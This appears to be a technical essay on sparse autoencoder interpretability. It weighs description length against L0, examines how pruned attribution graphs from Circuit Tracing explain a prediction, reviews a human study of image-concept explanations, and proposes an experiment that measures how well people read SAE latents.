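A message listing 200 latents is about three and a half times longer than one listing 50. The longer message is still far shorter than the 16,128 bits needed to send all 2,304 entries of Gemma's activation vector at the same precision, although the SAE's reconstruction is less accurate.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate their formula with Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. The formula gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activation. They report 13,993 bits for the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible 128-token text. They get that figure by multiplying the 1,999 bits for the latent's name by the 7 bits for its strength, but their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest message, but by much less than they suggest,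 and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

Minimizing description length and minimizing L0 can lead to different choices about whether to give a combination of features its own latent. Take two independent features, each on for 20% of tokens. With one latent each, L0 is 0.40, and encoding which latents are on takes an average of 1.44 bits per token. Adding a third latent for tokens with both features, and keeping the other two for tokens with only one, lowers L0 to 0.36 but raises the description length to 1.51 bits. If the features instead occur together on 15% of tokens, with each still on for 20%, the third latent lowers the description length from 1.44 bits to 1.18. So adding the combined latent always lowers L0, but it lowers description length only when the combination is common enough. Description length therefore seems a better rule for cases like "blue square",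 though it still depends on how often things occur in the data and not on what the language model computes.

Arranging latents in a hierarchy can also raise L0 while reducing the number of bits needed to describe a token. Suppose 20% of tokens concern animals, and a quarter of those concern birds. Using one latent for birds and another for all other animals gives an L0 of 0.20 and requires 0.90 bits per token. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only if "animal" is on, raises L0 to 0.25 but uses slightly fewer bits, 0.88 per token.

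### The best dictionary for handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with various widths and L0 values, all reaching a reconstruction error of 0.0150. They then rounded the latents' strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, to about 5 bits each, and calculated the description length from how often each latent took each value.

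The shortest messages came from dictionaries between the extremes, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. In narrower dictionaries with a higher L0, the latents were small fragments, and their strengths took up most of the message. In wider dictionaries with a lower L0, the latents looked like whole digits from the training set, and identifying which ones were active took up much more of the message. Makhzani and Frey had also found that an intermediate sparsity level worked best for digits, as measured by classification accuracy, so two quite different criteria gave similar results. Neither experiment tested which latents people could understand.

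Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length can't be used to choose an L0 for a given width, because it only works for comparing SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error. It can only be used to choose between combinations of width and L0, after someone has decided how much error to accept. A reader of the forum version asked whether one SAE might be better at a low accuracy and another at a high one. The reply was that this seemed likely if all strengths had the same precision, but nobody had tested it rigorously. If so, the best L0 depends on how much error is accepted.

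The criterion has a further problem for language models. The sender transmits the dictionary only once, so with enough text it adds almost nothing to the message length per token. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, about a million latents with 32 active give the same error as about ten million with 16 active. The first needs up to 864 bits per token and the second up to 485, so minimizing description length favors the larger dictionary. If the formula held at every width, the shortest message would use two latents per token from a dictionary of more than $10^{18}$. That extrapolation is absurd, but it shows that minimizing description length alone may not lead to a dictionary small enough to use.

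A person has to learn or look up what a latent means before its name is useful. Bits leave out that effort, because they measure the length of the message for a receiver that has already memorized the dictionary. They are a reasonable way to compare codes, but I doubt we can learn much from them about how many latents a person can read.

### Reading only the latents that matter

The main reply is that nobody needs to read 200 descriptions. If a few latents account for most of what the model does next, a person can read only those.

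Gao and colleagues found that zeroing one latent in GPT-2 small changed an effective 10 to 14% of the output scores, but this supports the reply less than it seems to. Before calculating the share, they subtracted the median change at each position, because raising every word's score equally leaves the model's probabilities the same. Random changes would give about 64%, so the latents' effects are clearly concentrated. But the measure covers 16 positions and a vocabulary of 50,257, so 10% is still about 80,000 scores, or 5,000 words at each position.

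It also counts how many words one latent affects, but the reader needs to know how many latents affect one word. A larger $k$ narrows each latent's effects but also adds active latents, so it doesn't necessarily make a token easier to read. Going from 32 to 128 active latents quadruples the number of effects to consider, while even a fall from 14% to 10%, the full reported range, would narrow each effect by less than a third.

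We could answer the reader's question by calculating the same ratio from the effects of all the active latents on the model's chosen word. For 200 latents with equal effects, the ratio would be 200. If the second latent had half the effect of the first, the third a third, and so on, it would be about 21. Plotting the ratio against L0 would show whether a denser dictionary gives the reader more latents that matter or mainly adds latents the reader can skip.

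### Pruning the graph of a prediction

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring how many latents a reader needs. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that replaces the neurons in a model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) with sparse latents. Each latent takes the activation at one layer as input and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest dictionary for a small 18-layer model had 10 million latents and an L0 of 88. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million latents and an L0 of 235. These L0s appear to cover all layers together, so they aren't directly comparable with the L0 of an SAE on a single layer.

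For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are the active latents at each token, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely outputs. The edges are the direct effects of one node on another. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so they prune the graph:

1. Ignore the signs of the edges and scale the ones entering each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$.
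2. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, whatever their length: $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$.
3. Rank the nodes by their total influence on the output, and keep the highest until they account for 80% of it.
4. Prune the edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way, keeping 98% of the influence.

Pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes, while the share of behavior explained falls by about 20%. The table shows results at different thresholds for one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of an invented organization. Completeness is the share of the nodes' important inputs that the graph accounts for. Pruned nodes and reconstruction errors both count as unexplained.

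| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes account for most of the completeness. The next 28 add 0.12, the next 82 add 0.13, and the last 99 add only 0.04. The prompt has about eight tokens, so the default graph has about seven nodes per token, which a person can read. The ranking also seems to pick out latents that matter. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent.

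This is good evidence for the reply, but acronyms are an easy case. Ameisen and colleagues write that a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is too much to take in at once. They group related latents by hand, since no automatic method was good enough. On the word "Digital" in another acronym prompt, for example, three latents respond to different forms of the word, but only the initial D matters for the answer, so the researchers combine them into one box in the diagram. The final diagrams are easy to follow, but the researchers chose not to measure how much of the behavior they explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

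They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds after a preliminary look at what gave interpretable results in their graph viewer. This was an informal judgement by experts, but unusually, it was about the whole explanation rather than single latents. They don't report how the size of a pruned graph changes with L0. It would be useful to know how many nodes a graph needs for a completeness of 0.70 when L0 is 50, 100, 200 and 400. If the number hardly changed, a high L0 would make a pruned graph very little harder to read.

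### The parts that a short reading omits

A completeness of 0.70 leaves 30% unexplained, and that part may be important. Some of it consists of latents that the reader could go back to, and the rest is reconstruction error, which has no description. The normalized error was 11.5% for the small model's largest dictionary and 21.7% for Haiku's. When the transcoder's reconstructions replaced the small model's MLP outputs, the model's most likely next token matched the original on only half of the test prompts.

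Errors can also be concentrated where a reader most needs an explanation. In one example, Haiku refuses a malware request that a user has disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so the graph can't show how the model recognized the request. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call their circuits only a partial description of the computation.

Pruning may remove a different kind of computation from the kind it keeps. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the parts of a language model's computation that each prediction requires. Sparser subgraphs captured shallow statistics, such as how common a word is. A sparse core in the early layers gave a rough prediction, which denser computation in later layers refined. The amount of computation required was also related to the model's uncertainty.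 These results suggest that a short explanation may describe the rough prediction better than the refinement, and that a cut-off suited to easy predictions may be too strict for hard ones. They don't show that pruned attribution graphs are shallow, because the study examined parts of the model itself and not SAE latents.

A pruned list is also useful only for the question used to prune it. Ranking latents by their influence on the next word is right for someone who asks why the model wrote that word, but it could hide a latent that has little effect on the next word and a large effect three sentences later. Someone checking a model for anything unexpected has no such question to rank by, and may need all 200 latents.

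Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the reconstruction error in place when editing a latent, since otherwise the measured effect includes the damage from poor reconstruction. That is right for testing one latent, but a stricter test of whether 20 latents are sufficient is to remove both the error and the other latents, and see whether the model still makes the same prediction. If the error stays, the model can still use information that none of the 20 describes.

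The descriptions may also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled several addition latents when they used only text examples. A latent that detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 seemed to detect sums ending in 5. They found these errors only because they could check every two-digit sum, and such a complete check isn't possible for most concepts.

### An experiment with image concepts

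No study seems to have measured how well people understand a token as the number of active latents varies. The closest experiment used images. For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations of an image classifier that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa". For each of ten images, people in these groups marked which concepts were present and then guessed which of four categories the classifier had chosen. The fourth group saw only example images from each category.

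| Explanation | Present concepts recognized | Median time per image | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | no such task | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People missed more concepts when they had more to check, perhaps partly because they spent less time on each one (1.4 seconds, down from 2.2). But their guesses about the classifier were equally good with 8 concepts and with 32, and barely better than with example images. Even at 1.4 seconds each, 200 concepts would take nearly five minutes to check.

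Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts, a limit supported mostly by participants' preferences. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how accurate each was, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and 6% chose 64. No participant had to work with more than 32. The task also differs from reading an SAE, where the list shows which latents are active and the hard part is putting them together. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers point out that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation.

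### A study of SAE readers

A similar study for language models could show people a token's active latents but not the text, and test how much they can work out:

1. Train SAEs of one design and width on the same layer, with L0 at 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400. Write the descriptions in the same way for all of them.
2. Give each participant the descriptions and strengths for one token, and ask which of four passages it came from. The wrong passages should contain the same word in other contexts, so that recognizing the word is not enough.
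3. Ask which of four words the model thought most likely to come next, and what would change if a particular latent were zeroed. Check the second answer by zeroing it.
4. On some tokens, include a latent that doesn't belong with the topic but is really active, and see whether people notice it.
5. For the SAEs with an L0 of 200 and 400, show some participants the full list, others only the 25 strongest latents, and others the 25 with the most influence on the output.
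6. Record the time taken, and give a control group descriptions from a different token.

The fifth step matters most because it tests on readers whether a shorter display can replace a sparser dictionary. If people predicted the next word well but missed the out-of-place latent, shortening the list would be safe for explaining predictions but not for audits.

With accuracy around 65%, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two conditions would take about 1,400 answers per condition. That is 140 people answering ten questions each, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are not independent. Researchers could add a condition in which a language model condenses the 200 descriptions into a paragraph. That might remove most of the reading, but they would also have to check what the summary left out, and the out-of-place latents in step 4 would be a simple way to do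 so.
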